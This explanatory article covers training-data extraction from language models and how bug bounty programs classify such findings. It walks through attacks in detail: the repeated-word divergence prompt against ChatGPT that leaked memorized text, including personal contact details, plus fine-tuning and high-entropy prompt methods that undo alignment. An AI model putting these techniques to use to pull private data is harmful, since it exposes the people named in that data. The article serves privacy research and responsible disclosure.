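# Extracted Training Data and Personal Information as Bug Bounty Findings

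## What is memorized training data, and what does a bug bounty pay for?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, by adjusting the numbers inside it (its parameters) to improve its predictions. The parameters retain some of the text so closely that the model can reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorization. Recovering this text by querying the model is called training data extraction. Most extracted text is ordinary material such as software licenses, news headlines and log files, but some of it is a real person's name, phone number or home address.

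A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products. Someone who gets a chatbot to print a stranger's phone number may report it to the chatbot's maker and ask for a bounty. Whether the report describes a security flaw depends on where the number came from and on what the company has agreed to treat as a leak.

### Why a model retains some passages

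Training works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a document of $T$ tokens, the procedure minimizes the loss, which adds up one penalty per token:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(w_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens}),$$

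where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to that token after the ones before it. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain of every next token. So, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, pointed out, the best possible solution to the task is to memorize the right continuation of every beginning in the training set. The formula makes no distinction between learning that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" and learning that seven particular digits follow somebody's name.

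Models don't have room to do this for everything. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training set is perhaps seven terabytes. Once the data exceed the model's capacity, it retains less detail from single passages and learns more patterns that help with many.

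A model is more likely to memorize passages that recur in its training data, because each repetition adjusts the model in the same direction. Carlini and colleagues found a natural experiment on this in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One web page in its training data repeated the same Reddit links, some a handful of times and one 359 times. The researchers gave the model the common beginning of the links and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest version of GPT-2 produced every link that occurred 33 times or more, and none of the listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer. A medium-sized version produced about half of the links and the smallest produced none, so memorization depends on model size as well as repetition.

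Repetition also protects a passage against forgetting. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models whose makers published the training data and many intermediate versions. It split the change in a passage's loss at each training step into the part caused by the passage itself and the part caused by all other training data. Memorized passages benefited more from their own appearances. On a scale where 1 means that a passage's own update points exactly in the direction that improves its prediction, heavily repeated memorized passages averaged 0.3 to 0.4, rare memorized ones about 0.25, and passages that the model did not memorize about 0.18. But the other training data kept worsening the model's predictions of the heavily repeated passages, and only further repeats reversed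 this. For the rare memorized passages, the other updates mostly pointed in unrelated directions and had little effect. The study covers only 32 passages of each kind and simulates the updates, so the numbers are rough, but it offers a reason why a passage that appears once or twice can stay memorized throughout training.

Text with distinctive wording also seems more likely to be memorized. Morris and colleagues trained a small model past its capacity on deduplicated, mostly English text, and found that the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. The model could recite one Japanese sequence in full from a single token. *Memory Dial* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite: at every memorization strength tested, the model predicted frequent sequences better than rare ones. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how memorization is measured. *Memory Dial*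 scores how well the model predicts a text, and stock phrases are easy for any model to predict. Morris and colleagues subtract what a reference model could have predicted anyway, so stock phrases score low and unusual passages score high. Their measure is more relevant to phone numbers and access keys, because general knowledge of English doesn't help a model guess them.

### The GPT-2 extraction

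Before 2020, many people assumed that large models would not leak their training data in practice, because developers trained them on huge collections for only a few passes and the models did about as well on new text as on their training data. GPT-2's loss, for example, was only about 10 percent lower on its training data than on new text. Carlini and colleagues showed that a small number of training passages nevertheless had abnormally low loss, and that an outsider could find them.

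For "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", a team generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and ranked them by several measures of how likely they were to be memorized. One measure picked out text that GPT-2 gave a high probability but that an ordinary file compression program could not compress much. The team took 1,800 candidates from the top of the rankings, searched for each on the web, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They found 604 distinct memorized passages. Of these, 46 named individuals in text other than news, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private people. One sample included a researcher's full name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address. The researcher had posted these online as contact information for a software project, and later allowed a redacted version to appear in the paper.

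Much of the present concern began with that sample, although it was tiny next to GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text. Carlini and colleagues thought it greatly understated the problem, since they had inspected few candidates and used simple prompts.

### Extractable and discoverable memorization

A measure of how much a model has memorized must specify what access the tester has to the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) uses two definitions. A training example $x$ is *extractably memorized* if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt $p$ that makes the model output $x$. It is *discoverably memorized* if the model outputs $x$ when prompted with the text that preceded $x$ in the training set.

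Suppose a developer trains a model on a line from a plumber's website, "For burst pipes ring Dana Whitlock on 555-0142". If a stranger who has never visited the site tries various prompts and gets the model to print the line, that is extractable memorization. Discoverable memorization is tested by someone who already knows part of the text. For example, an engineer at the developer looks up the line in the training data and enters "For burst pipes ring Dana Whitlock on", and the model continues with the phone number.

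A bounty hunter nearly always works without access to the model's training data. Earlier studies had found that many models discoverably memorize roughly 1 percent of their training data, while the GPT-2 attack had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001 percent. Nasr and colleagues concluded that most of this gap arose because attackers had extracted training text but could not confirm that it was training text. They tested nine open models whose training data anyone can search, and counted a success whenever 50 consecutive tokens of output appeared verbatim in the training set. Between about 0.2 and 1.4 percent of the output consisted of such text. They also extracted training data from ChatGPT with a divergence attack, a prompt that pushes a chat model out of its conversational behavior.

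Neither definition accounts for text that a model completes by luck or because it is predictable. A model can complete "to whom it may" correctly without having memorized any particular letter. Morris and colleagues found that once the deduplicated training set was large enough, their models completed unseen text about as often as training text, so they attributed the remaining "extractions" to generalization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, accept the problem but disagree that it makes extraction poor evidence of memorization. They run the same procedure on comparable text that the model cannot have trained on, and claim memorization only where the model does clearly better on the training text. Using ten-token endings from Wikipedia, they estimated that about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. With 50-token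 endings, that share fell to nearly zero.

Cooper and colleagues add a second condition, which bears directly on security. To count as extractable, text must also come out with near certainty within a realistic number of queries. By their test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 queries could expect to get only 12.3 percent of the book verbatim. Some of the remainder would take longer to appear than the universe has existed, so it is hard to call that text a leak even though it is in the parameters.

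### How a bounty program handles a report

Synack's *What is a bug bounty program* describes the usual stages of a program. The company first publishes a policy that lists the products outsiders may test, the testing rules, the reward tiers and the terms of safe harbor, its promise not to take legal action against research that follows the rules. A researcher then picks a target and submits a report describing the flaw, its impact and the steps to reproduce it. The company or a contractor then triages the report by checking whether the finding is valid, in scope and new.

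Many companies run their programs through a platform. On HackerOne, one of the larger ones, a report starts as "new". If the program uses HackerOne's triage staff, the report moves to "pending program review" after they validate it, and the customer's team then reviews the finding and its severity. "Triaged" means the customer has a confirmed flaw to repair, but according to HackerOne's *Report States*, a triaged report can in rare cases still end up as a duplicate or as "informative".

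Severity is the company's grade for how bad the flaw is. GitLab's published *HackerOne Process* describes how the software company's staff first filter out reports that are out of scope, duplicates or descriptions of intended features, then score the rest using CVSS, a common industry scale for the seriousness of vulnerabilities. GitLab has separate procedures for exposed secrets, such as access tokens, and for exposed personal data. According to the platform Bugcrowd, rewards scale with the severity of each valid bug. A report of extracted training data can therefore be true, reproducible and upsetting but earn nothing, because the program's scope excludes that kind of finding and staff never grade it.

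The security property at stake in a data leak is confidentiality. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen official definitions of *confidentiality* in its glossary. The most widely used is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", including the means of protecting personal privacy. Several others require that sensitive information not reach unauthorized parties. Under either kind of definition, a breach requires a distinction between people who may have the information and people who may not, and someone entitled to make that distinction. For a payroll file or a private message, it is easy to tell who may have the information.

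### Leaks that look the same on the screen

A user who sees a stranger's details in a chat window can't tell from that alone how they got there. The cause may be training data extraction, but several other faults look the same to the user, and bounty programs can handle some of them much more easily.

The plainest case is a server that sends one user's stored conversations to another. In December 2024, Sandeep Hodkasia, the founder of the security company AppSecure, noticed that when a user edited a prompt to get a new answer, Meta's AI chatbot assigned a number to the prompt and its response. He changed the number in his own network traffic, and Meta's servers sent back someone else's prompt and response. The numbers were easy to guess, and the servers did not check whether the person asking was allowed to see the content, according to TechRadar's *Meta patches worrying security bug which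 could have exposed user AI prompts*. Hodkasia reported the bug on December 26 and received $10,000. Meta fixed it on January 24, 2025, and found no evidence of abuse.

The language model had no part in this. The same mistake in a photo album or an online shop would have exposed photos or orders, and security teams have dealt with it for decades. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) also describes another episode, in which the Meta AI app had been showing conversations in a public feed after users "shared" them, often without understanding what that meant. Meta insisted that this was not a bug. Strangers could read personal chats in both cases, but only Hodkasia had bypassed a restriction that Meta meant to enforce.

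A model can also reveal what another person is currently putting into it. Its answers depend on both its parameters and its context, which is the text that the surrounding software supplies with each request, such as instructions, earlier messages and attached files. If a programming error in a clinic's booking assistant puts one patient's message into the context for the next patient's question, the assistant might quote that message. The first patient would then have lost control of private information, but the leak would not have come from training. Correcting the software would stop this kind of leak, but it would not remove memorized text, which stays in every copy of the model's parameters.

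Many chatbots search the web, load a page into the context and repeat parts of it. A phone number repeated this way shows only that the page is online. Cooper and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by giving a model 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and telling it to repeat them. The model copied both sets at equal rates, so a successful copy was not evidence of memorization.

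### Whose secret?

In the Meta case, the secret belonged to the person who typed the prompt. It is harder to say whose secret was exposed in the GPT-2 sample, because the researcher's phone number was on a public page that anyone could have found with a search engine. Carlini and colleagues granted that such details were not secret but argued that releasing them could still violate privacy. They relied on a view known as contextual integrity, which holds that information does harm when it travels outside the setting its owner meant it for. Contact details that are harmless on a software project's page are unwelcome in an answer to someone else's question.

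In worse examples, GPT-2 reproduced pages that their owners had since taken down, and it described a real murder from 2013 but named as the killer a victim of an unrelated nightclub shooting. The details of both events came from public text. Outputs like these can harm people, but a bounty program that pays for breaches of confidentiality has to find a restriction that someone broke. It is unclear whose secret, if anyone's, a model discloses when it repeats text that its developer gathered from the public web.

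## How did researchers extract training data from ChatGPT?

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, which about a hundred million people were using every week. Earlier extraction from GPT-2 had not exposed a company's product, because anyone could download that model. The team found the method by accident. On July 11 Milad Nasr was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved very strangely if a prompt contained something like "and then say poem poem poem". The team did not recognize the output as training data until July 31, when a first analysis found long stretches of it in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Other people noticed the same behavior in early August and posted about it, but they did not realize that ChatGPT was revealing training data.

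### Why ChatGPT looked safe

The team studied gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to programmers for a small fee per query. They started with the method that had worked on other models, which was to prompt the model with a random five-token fragment of Wikipedia, let it continue the text, and repeat this a very large number of times. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, treats the fragment as the beginning of a document and continues it. Occasionally the continuation is a memorized document.

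OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo further to answer people helpfully and decline certain requests, a process called alignment. This interferes with the standard extraction method, which is to give a model the start of a passage and let it continue. The chat software puts markers around the user's message, and the model starts writing only after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a user can't have it finish a half-written sentence as if it were in the middle of a web page. If the user asks for a continuation in plain words, the model may not comply. Nasr and colleagues gave it a passage about the BBC that stopped just before the number of staff, and asked it to copy the passage and continue it. The model replied that they had not given it complete information about the staff, though they later showed that it had memorized the passage.

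To measure this, they asked the model several thousand times to write a few random tokens and then continue, and collected 50 million tokens of output. They compared this output with nine terabytes of public web text and found that only 0.02 percent of its tokens belonged to runs of at least 50 tokens that appeared verbatim in that text. The standard method gave a rate of 0.85 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably comparable OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting. That was the highest rate among the nine models with unpublished training data that the team tested.

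At this point, it was unclear whether alignment had stopped the chat model from emitting memorized text or had only made that text harder to extract.

### Asking for one word forever

The team then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It wrote the word several hundred times, then began to write other text. Much of this was nonsense, but a small part was copied from the training data. This text varied from one run to the next, so the researchers could send the request many times, discard the repeated words and search the rest for matches. One run with "poem" produced the email signature of a real founder and chief executive, with a cell phone number and an email address.

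The attack worked only with words that form a single token. When asked to repeat a word made of two or more tokens, the model either kept repeating it correctly or replied that continuing would not be productive. Among single-token words, "company" led to memorized text 164 times as often as "know", partly because some words made the model diverge less often and partly because some yielded less training text even when it did diverge. The prompt did not need to ask for endless repetition, since the model often diverged after fewer than 200 repetitions.

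The attack raised the rate of copied text about 150-fold, from 0.02 percent to roughly 3 percent. In the strongest setting, more than 5 percent of the output consisted of verbatim 50-token runs. The table compares this with some other rates that Nasr and colleagues measured.

| Model | Prompting method | Share of output in verbatim runs of 50 or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Random web fragments | 0.031% |
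| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Random web fragments | 0.135% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | Random web fragments | 0.789% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Random web fragments | 0.852% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Request to copy random tokens and continue | 0.02% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Divergence attack | Roughly 3%; over 5% in the strongest setting |

So alignment had only hidden the text. To test how well, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from the chat model, removed the last 50 tokens from each, and asked the model to complete them. It produced the exact ending in 3.5 percent of cases and a near match in another 4 percent, even though it had written out every passage in full under the divergence attack. Given the same beginnings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75 percent of them exactly.

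OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, so the text that both models memorized must come from the earlier, main stage of training. The result also means that the usual audit for discoverable memorization, if run on the finished chat model, would have missed more than 90 percent of text that the model had certainly memorized. Nasr and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had run a privacy analysis before launch, because the company described such analyses for GPT-4 and for the coding assistant Copilot. If it did, the analysis may have missed the problem for this reason.

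### What came out

For about $200 worth of queries, the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, totaling several megabytes. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000. Much of the material was ordinary web text, such as copyright headers, alphabetical lists of countries, fragments of JavaScript and bibliographies. When the repeated word was "book" or "poem", the model sometimes produced paragraphs from novels or complete poems, including "The Raven". When the word was obscene, the model was more likely to produce explicit text. In a few places it joined two memorized texts, such as the wording of two software licenses. Some outputs also contained long random strings that the model was very unlikely to have produced by chance, including a Bitcoin address and web links containing one-time codes.

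To find personal details, the researchers examined 15,000 outputs. They searched for the usual patterns of phone and fax numbers, email addresses and physical addresses, and used a language model to find oddly formatted ones, as well as social media handles, links, names and birthdays. Then they looked up each candidate in their nine terabytes of web text. They found memorized personal details in 16.9 percent of the outputs. Among the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8 percent contained real ones. Together, these figures imply that about one output in five seemed to contain personal details, and that about one in seven of those had no match in the web text.

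"Real" here means only that the detail appeared in the web text, so the model had not made it up. A phone number could be real in this sense and no longer work. The researchers also defined personal details broadly, counting a link the same as a home address. By their percentage, about 2,500 of the 15,000 outputs contained such details, but elsewhere in the paper they mention information about "dozens of individuals". They give no breakdown by type that would reconcile the two figures, so it is hard to tell how many outputs contained something a person would mind strangers seeing, which a bounty program would want to know. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* opens by calling ChatGPT full of sensitive private information, a stronger claim than the study's numbers support.

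### Several megabytes, or a gigabyte?

Nasr and colleagues extracted several megabytes of training data from ChatGPT and estimated by extrapolation that about one gigabyte could be extracted. 404 Media wrote that with enough money they could have extracted gigabytes. The confusion comes partly from the paper's abstract, in which they wrote that an adversary can extract "gigabytes of training data" from several kinds of model, including ChatGPT.

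The problem resembles estimating how many fish live in a lake from a few catches. Ecologists often mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next. This works if every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model emits some memorized passages much more readily than others. The team instead used a method by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing that works from how often each passage has come up so far. In its simplest form, it estimates the probability that the next memorized passage will be a new one as

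$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of passages that have come up exactly once, and $N$ is the number of memorized passages drawn so far, repeats included. In the ChatGPT data, 93 percent of the passages had come up once, 4 percent twice, and nearly all the others only a handful of times. For 10,000 passages in those proportions the formula gives a probability of a little over 80 percent, so the supply was nowhere near exhausted when the team stopped. To look further ahead, they used a smoothed version of the formula to simulate the next draw, updated the counts, and repeated this many times.

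The simulation gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. This is less text than it sounds, because the sequences overlap and a 60-token passage contains eleven of them. Nasr and colleagues did not trust the figure, because the same method had given far too low a bound for GPT-Neo 6B, an open model they could query as much as they liked. Using a billion tokens of that model's output, the method gave a lower bound of 3.6 million sequences, but when they generated 500 times as much output, they found more than 30 million. The estimates stabilized only after about 500 million extracted examples, and the researchers had less than a thousandth of that number for ChatGPT.

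The researchers compared ChatGPT with open models by plotting how the number of distinct sequences grew as each model emitted more memorized text. ChatGPT's curve rose faster than that of any open model and hardly flattened. If it eventually flattens as GPT-Neo 6B's does, ChatGPT has memorized hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, or about a gigabyte of text.

The gigabyte estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the two models' curves have the same shape, and there is no particular reason why they should. GPT-Neo 6B is a base model of known size, while OpenAI has not disclosed the size or training of gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers expected the true total to be higher, because their web text did not include everything OpenAI had trained on. When they searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found about twice as many matches as their automatic check had. Nobody has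 extracted a gigabyte, but it seems a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude.

### Why repetition made the model diverge

Nasr and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had memorized so much because it was trained on the same documents many times. A company that serves a model to millions of people saves money by making it small and training it for longer. Good web text is scarce, so longer training means more passes over the same documents. To test this, the team ran their extraction on open models that other researchers had trained on subsets of one web collection, with different numbers of passes. More passes led to more extractable text. This supports a link between repeated passes and memorization, but whether it applies to ChatGPT depends on how OpenAI trained it.

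The team measured the divergence in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI disclosed token probabilities for that model but not for the chat model. After the model had repeated a single-token word about 250 times, the probability that it would write the word again fell rapidly from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99 percent even after several thousand repetitions.

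The researchers' proposed explanation is based on how training documents are joined into one long text, with a special end-of-text token between them. The model learns that whatever comes before this token is irrelevant to what follows. A user who could enter the token might be able to make a chat model ignore its prompt and start a new document, but OpenAI prevents this. The researchers suspected that repeating one word many times has a similar effect. They could not inspect ChatGPT's internals, so they studied LLaMA 7B, an open model that also diverges from repeating the word. As the repetitions continued, the values the model computed for the repeated token came to resemble those for the token that marks the beginning of a text. However, LLaMA 7B did not emit training data when it diverged, so the experiment may help explain why models stop repeating a word, but not why ChatGPT then reproduced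 web pages.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out the mechanism in more detail on open models from the LLaMA and Mistral families. At each position in a text, a language model uses a process called attention to set how much weight to give each earlier token. Models put disproportionate weight on the first token, whatever it is, and this seems to help them write fluently. Researchers call the first token an attention sink.

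In LLaMA-2, Yona and colleagues traced the habit to two steps. The first attention layer marks the opening token. A neuron further on reacts to the mark by adding very large values to the model's internal representation of that token, and later layers then give it a lot of attention. The trouble is that the first layer can't distinguish an opening token from a long run of identical ones. Suppose $S_n$ is a fixed prompt followed by $n$ copies of the token $x$, and $S^*$ is the token $x$ standing alone. Yona and colleagues proved that

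$$\text{representation of the last token of } S_n \;\longrightarrow\; \text{representation of } S^* \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

This happens because attention computes a weighted average over the text so far. As copies of the word accumulate, the prompt's share of the average shrinks toward zero, and what remains looks like the word by itself at the start of a text. In LLaMA-2, the effect was clear within 500 repetitions. When the researchers switched off the neurons responsible for the abnormally large values, those values fell sharply for both the opening token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the same mechanism produces both. Longer words probably didn't work on ChatGPT because their tokens alternate, so the average never comes to resemble one token on its own.

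The mechanism accounts for a model losing track of its instructions, but a model in that state may still write nonsense. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, studied what distinguishes the cases in which it recites training data. They gave Llama 2 70B 500 different requests to repeat a token, and it diverged in 78 percent of them. They then tracked how uncertain the model was about each next token, using the entropy

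$$H_t = -\sum_{u} p_{t,u} \log p_{t,u},$$

where $p_{t,u}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $u$ at position $t$. Entropy is near zero when the model is sure of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Just before the model began to recite memorized text, entropy jumped and stayed high for a number of tokens in a row. Neither plain repetition nor nonsense typically showed such a long, high spike. The spike did not guarantee that memorized text would follow, but memorized text did not seem to occur without it.

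This fits the idea of a reset. Almost anything could come next at the start of a new document, but once the model writes the opening words of a passage it has memorized, the rest follows with near certainty. Ko and colleagues used the finding to build better attacks by searching for strings of tokens that keep the entropy as high as possible. They reached verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2 percent on Llama 2 70B. The search requires access to the model's parameters, so an outsider could not run it on ChatGPT. They also concluded that asking for repetition is an unreliable way to make a model diverge.

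All of these experiments used other models instead of ChatGPT. They convincingly explain how repetition could have made ChatGPT output its training data, but only OpenAI could confirm this explanation for gpt-3.5-turbo.

### Disclosure and OpenAI's response

The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on August 30, 2023. They waited 90 days, a standard period in computer security for letting a company fix a flaw, and published on November 28. They also sent early drafts to the makers of the other models in the study. As far as they knew, the attack worked on no other production model they had tested.

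When 404 Media tried the attack around the time of publication, it failed, and the summary of the request read "Repeating 'poem' request denied". OpenAI did not immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment. The researchers wrote that they had given OpenAI 90 days to address the issue and believed it was now safe to publish, and their acknowledgments thanked the company for its "collaboration in mitigating the vulnerability". This is a weaker claim than 404 Media attributed to them, which was that OpenAI had "patched it out". OpenAI evidently knew of the flaw and acted on it, and by late November ChatGPT was refusing at least one form of the request, but refusing to repeat a word does not remove any memorized text.

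Neither Nasr and colleagues nor 404 Media mentions a bounty, a severity grade or a decision about whether the finding was in scope. Bounty hunters therefore can't use the most famous extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot as a precedent for how a vendor would classify or pay for a similar report.

### The fine-tuning attack

A later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. In it, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) presented two attacks that undo a model's alignment and reported recovering thousands of training examples from proprietary models such as ChatGPT.

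The newer attack uses fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Some vendors sell this as a service, so a business can adapt a model to its own style or subject without seeing the parameters. Ko and colleagues write that the researchers fine-tuned production models on either public text or text the models had memorized, and the models then regurgitated training data. This is not very surprising after the experiment with the 1,000 passages. Alignment is itself a fairly short round of extra training on a model that has already memorized its data, and another short round can apparently reverse it.

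The success of such an attack depends on what the attacker already has. Ko and colleagues tried it on two aligned open models without using any of the models' training data, and extraction rates were only 2.8 percent on Llama 3-Instruct 70B and 1.0 percent on Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B. In their own variant, they first fine-tuned the models on questions paired with answers to different questions, which weakened the chat behavior and confused the models, and then applied their high-entropy prompts. This raised the rates to as much as 18.8 and 10.6 percent.

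Researchers have also found evidence in more recent commercial models, though it concerns books. *Fine Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into paragraphs. Given summaries from books outside the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 90 percent of the paragraphs.

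A bounty program might reasonably treat the fine-tuning attack differently from the divergence attack, which anyone with access to ChatGPT could carry out by asking it to repeat a word. Fine-tuning requires a paying customer to deliberately retrain a copy of the model, and the extracted text comes from that copy.

### What still works

Google has repeated the divergence attack on its own models and reported the results in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that model family. Google staff prompted the models 3,750 times, using 125 different single-token characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59 percent of the time, and the smaller Gemini 2.0 models about 69 percent. When the models did not diverge, they often refused to repeat the character or seemed confused by the request. About 0.2 percent of the text that followed a divergence matched training data, and the matching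 text was often boilerplate code or web content.

Two years after the disclosure, repetition still made a leading model stray from its task more often than not, but far less training data came out. The rate was less than a tenth of the roughly 3 percent for ChatGPT in 2023. The comparison is loose. The true drop may be larger, because Google could check outputs against its real training data, which catches matches an outsider would miss. But the ChatGPT study found that some words worked over a hundred times better than others, and an attacker would look for the best ones instead of averaging over 125 characters.

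Google also tested for discoverable memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of more than 700,000 training documents and comparing its next 50 tokens with the original. The newer Gemini models reproduced less than any of Google's earlier models, and a larger share of the matches were inexact. An automatic detector found no personal information in the memorized outputs. This is a fairly strong result because the detector is designed to flag too much rather than too little. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also reported no personal information in the memorized outputs of Google's smaller open models. But the Gemini result does not cover the divergence attack, and the ChatGPT study showed that this kind of test can miss a lot of memorization in an aligned model. Cooper and colleagues note that a failed extraction is not evidence that the model has not memorized the text, since another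 prompt might still extract it.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. All four produced some near-verbatim text, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so without a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. When the researchers checked again on December 9, after a 90-day disclosure period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Gemini 2.5 hardly leaks when tested with repeated characters but reproduces a large part of a well-known novel when simply asked to continue it, so a model's extraction rate means little unless the attack is reported with it.

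The book method has a serious limitation for finding personal details because it starts from text the attacker already has. The divergence attack needed no such text, which let it turn up contact details of people the researchers had never heard of. Google did not report how often divergent outputs contained personal information in the Gemini test, so there is no Gemini figure to compare with the 16.9 percent that Nasr and colleagues measured on ChatGPT.

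## Which programs pay for extracted training data?

The divergence attack led to no public bounty decision, so anyone who extracts training data today has to rely on companies' written rules, few of which mention extraction. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. Thirty-six percent of the companies had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. Four policies accepted reports of "data leakage" from models, the category closest to training data extraction, and two excluded them. Nine policies accepted reports of model extraction, which means stealing the model itself, and one excluded them.

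Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven of the best-known developers, lists only Google and Meta as accepting training data extraction. It omits Microsoft, which has the most detailed rules on the subject, and Google has since rewritten its program.

### Google's two conditions

In October 2023, during the 90-day disclosure period for the ChatGPT attack, Google published criteria for bugs in its AI products. The criteria include a category for training data extraction, which Google defined as reconstructing "verbatim training examples that contain sensitive information". Google accepts extraction that leaks "sensitive, non-public information" and rejects extraction of anything nonsensitive or public.

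Information therefore has to be both nonpublic and sensitive to qualify. The phone number of Dana Whitlock, the imaginary plumber, would not qualify because it is on her website, even if she objected to a chatbot giving it out. A line from a private customer file that had ended up in the training data would qualify if Google agreed that it was sensitive. Almost none of the training data that Nasr and colleagues confirmed in ChatGPT's output would have qualified, because they confirmed it by finding the same text on the public web.

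Google added that extraction is "also called membership inference", which is wrong by the usual definition. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data, which does not require recovering any text. Google would probably reject a report that showed only membership, even if the researcher cited that remark, because it accepts only attacks that reconstruct an item from the training set.

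The criteria belonged to Google's Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays for harmful ways of using a product's features rather than conventional security holes. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contains the same conditions for extraction and sets payments using a grid of impact and probability. Impact includes the potential for privacy violations and the number of users at risk. Probability includes what the attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to notice. Findings that score high on both earn up to $13,337, while those that score low on both earn only a credit in Google's hall of fame.

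Google gave no example of how it would score an extraction. An attack that reliably produced many people's private records would presumably score high, especially since those people couldn't notice it. A single private phone number that appeared once in several thousand queries would probably score low on impact because it affects one person. On Google's grid, a low impact score pays at most $1,337, and more likely $100 to $500 or the credit alone.

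### The October 2025 program

These rules no longer govern AI reports, which Google moved from the Abuse program to a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The basic maximum reward is $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000.

Google appears to have dropped extraction as a named category. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the attacks the program covers, including changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, stealing model parameters, planting lasting changes in a victim's AI environment, and using server features without authorization. Training data extraction is not on the list, and Infosecurity Magazine's coverage does not mention it either.

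The nearest category is sensitive data exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of such data. It pays up to $15,000 for Google's flagship products, such as Search and the Gemini apps, and for standard products, such as AI Studio. The maximum for other products is $10,000. If Google now handles extraction under this category, the top payment has gone up slightly.

But the sensitive data exfiltration category seems to have been written with a different attack in mind. The phrase about the user's approval suits a case where a malicious email tricks Gemini into sending out the contents of a user's inbox without their consent. A person whose details are in the training data may never have used Gemini. Still, Infosecurity Magazine describes the list of qualifying flaws as open-ended, and it would be odd for Google to refuse a report of confidential records coming out of its model. Going by these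 press accounts, Google would most likely consider such a report as sensitive data exfiltration, but has not promised to.

The program also excludes content issues, the vendors' term for objectionable or false model output that they handle outside their security bounties. Google asks people to report these through the product's feedback function. Extracted text is also model output, so Google's triage staff have an easy reason to redirect a report if the researcher sends only a transcript and doesn't explain whose private data it contains.

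### Microsoft's grades

Microsoft rates findings on a scale, whereas Google's old rule only divided them into acceptable and unacceptable. The November 2024 version of Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems has a category called inferential information disclosure, which covers attacks that use the model itself, for instance through ordinary queries, to infer something about its training data, its parameters or other people's inputs. If a researcher gets the same data from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft classes the finding as information disclosure instead.

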